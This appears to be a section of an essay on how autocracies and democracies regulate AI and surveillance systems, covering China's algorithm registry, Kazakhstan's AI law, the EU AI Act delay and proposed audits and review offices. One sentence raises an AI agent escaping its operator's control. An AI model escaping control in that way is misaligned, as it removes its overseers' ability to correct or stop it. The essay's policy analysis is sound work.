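States that put AI first do regulate it. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or help people mobilise. As *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains, companies have to file details of the system and a self-assessment, and update the filing when the system changes. The first filings the regulator publicised included those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Later rules on generated media and chatbots added identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions.

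Some of the 2022 rules protect ordinary people. They require platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations, forbid them to use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices, and require delivery companies to protect their workers when software assigns orders. A courier given an impossible eight-minute delivery deadline benefits from a regulator that can order the company to change it, even if the regulator is unelected.

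But the registry covers online services, so the police do not have to file a description of the software they use to watch petitioners. The public sees only a short summary of each registered algorithm, and the regulator keeps the rest. The registry therefore makes companies accountable to the state and gives the state more information about systems that influence the public, without making the state accountable to anyone.

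China does have one law that covers its own agencies, the 2021 law on personal information. It lets people ask for an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them and refuse those that software makes alone. If an agency breaks the law, its superiors or the responsible regulator can order it to stop. The law was already in force when Zhengzhou officials used the depositors' data, but the city treated the case mainly as a breach of discipline and of the health-code rules.

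The 15th Five-Year Plan gives AI safety much more space than earlier plans did. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The previous plan only briefly mentioned safety technology, while the new one calls for managing risk over a system's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, but Concordia does not take this as a sign that a comprehensive AI law is close.

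These measures could reduce serious risks. If a security assessment stops a company from releasing a model that helps people make weapons, everyone is safer, including people in other countries. An emergency system could also help the government contain an AI agent that escapes its operator's control. China's leaders want much the same result as the public on risks like these, so government control does a lot to protect people. But it offers little protection when the danger comes from officials using a system exactly as their leaders intend.

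Kazakhstan's law on AI took effect in January 2026. It classifies systems by risk, requires labels on AI-generated content, and bans uses such as covert manipulation and scoring people by their social behaviour. It constrains companies more broadly than China's registry does. It can also apply to state bodies that use AI, but other laws can create exceptions to some of its bans. The ministry that President Tokayev set up to spread AI also supervises the law. If the interior ministry used facial recognition unlawfully, the AI ministry would have to act against another part of Tokayev's government while trying to meet his target of total AI adoption by 2029.

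### The same features in democracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems to find out what makes them useful for authoritarian practices. Two are in autocracies: the police platform in Xinjiang, and Sfera, the facial-recognition system in Moscow's metro. The other four are American number-plate cameras, British police vans with live facial recognition, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, and Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The paper examines each system at ten stages, from the original idea to its current use.

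Sania and colleagues found similar weaknesses in oversight in democracies and autocracies. Moscow presented Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a modern way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement. In the United States, police who search the number-plate database have to record why, but many write something too vague for an auditor to check. Israeli analysts were supposed to verify the targets chosen by Lavender, the army's AI system. According to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, some spent about 20 seconds on each, checking only that the target was male. The army says that its analysts verify each target against international law and its own rules.

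The study doesn't show that the type of government makes little difference. The researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left the features that limit it for later work. Six systems with very different purposes are also too few to support a general rule. The study's own evidence includes an important difference, since officials have formally shut down only the Amsterdam system.

Amsterdam tested its model, Slimme Check, for bias before using it and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often. After the developers corrected this, the model was biased against other groups in a pilot and did worse than the existing process. City officials used these results to justify ending the project. A mayor who had promised a great success and was the only person to see the results would have found it easier to continue.

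Russia's metro system also led to a court ruling against the government, but the ruling was not enforced. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an imprisoned protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a Russian court fined him. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800. The court could still hear the case because the events took place before Russia left its jurisdiction in September 2022. But Russia's parliament had already passed a law against carrying out such judgments. The ruling now matters more in countries that still accept the court's authority, where protesters can cite it against their own police.

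Competition puts pressure on democracies as well. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, cut or reclaim benefits. The duties for such systems include testing them, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. Public bodies also have to assess the effect on people's rights, and people can ask for an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

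The European Commission argued, fairly, that companies could not comply in time because the technical standards were not ready. It also presented the amendment as a way to make European companies more competitive. If a risk model wrongly flags a parent in 2026, that parent will have to rely on older laws, such as the EU's data protection rules. But the legislature postponed the duties in public, and voters can replace it. The Act's bans on the most dangerous uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

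### What is possible without full political reform

Some safeguards don't require free elections or a new constitution. A government could publish a register of the AI systems its agencies use, as Amnesty International recommended to the Dutch government, and let outsiders audit the systems that affect people's income or freedom. Audits work best when the auditor can test the system itself. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model after public records requests and months of negotiation, and found that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. Few autocracies would hand over such a model, but one could let a foreign university or an international body examine it confidentially and publish the results.

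The Dutch case shows that a right to human review, which is popular with lawmakers, may achieve little. Officials reviewed the applications that the model selected, but they were under pressure to recover money, could not see the reasons for a score, and applied a rule that treated small mistakes like fraud. A useful review would come from a different office, where the reviewer could see the evidence and overturn the decision. Unless it has good evidence of fraud, the agency should also keep paying the benefit until the review is over, because a family can otherwise lose its home before it wins its case.

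Governments can also restrict what a system can do. Sania and colleagues recommend strict limits on data sharing between agencies and on how long they keep data, and performance standards that a system must meet before a pilot begins. In Henan, software that turned a health code red only after a laboratory or contact tracer entered a medical reason would have made the abuse harder. A permanent log of every manual change would have identified the officials at once. Such limits suit a government that worries about disobedient local officials, and they also protect citizens from those officials.

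Foreign suppliers can set conditions when a government has no reason to set them for itself. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies over their role in Xinjiang. An exporting country could likewise require buyers of surveillance AI to accept outside inspections, and cut off updates if they refuse. This would work best for systems that need foreign chips or regular support, and badly where a rival supplier sells without such conditions. Autocracies have already been especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China.

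Lenders can go further and create a forum. The World Bank has had an Inspection Panel since 1993. People harmed by a Bank project can complain to the panel, which reports its findings to the Bank's directors. The same arrangement could cover a loan for a digital welfare system, but a government can avoid the scrutiny by doing without the loan. In 2000, after the panel criticised a plan to resettle about 58,000 farmers in the Chinese province of Qinghai, China withdrew its request for the money and went ahead without the Bank. A poor country would find that harder, while the UAE would hardly need the loan.

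The main objection to all these measures is that they become symbolic where nobody can enforce them. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for procedures that make a system look legitimate without restraining it. A government could appoint a friendly auditor, publish a register that omits the police, and set up a review office that never overturns a decision. Citizens might then be worse off than if the government had done nothing, because it could point to these procedures when anyone complained.

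The objection is strongest for safeguards meant to restrain the leaders themselves. It is weaker for those that leaders want to use against their subordinates, as the punishments in Zhengzhou suggest. Outsiders can also test whether a safeguard is real by looking for decisions that went against the government. An audit office that has made a powerful ministry switch off a system it wanted to keep has some independence. If a review office has heard 10,000 appeals and upheld none, either the software makes almost no mistakes or the reviewers aren't free to find them. If the government allowed it, an outside auditor could re-examine 200 of those cases at random to find out which explanation is right.
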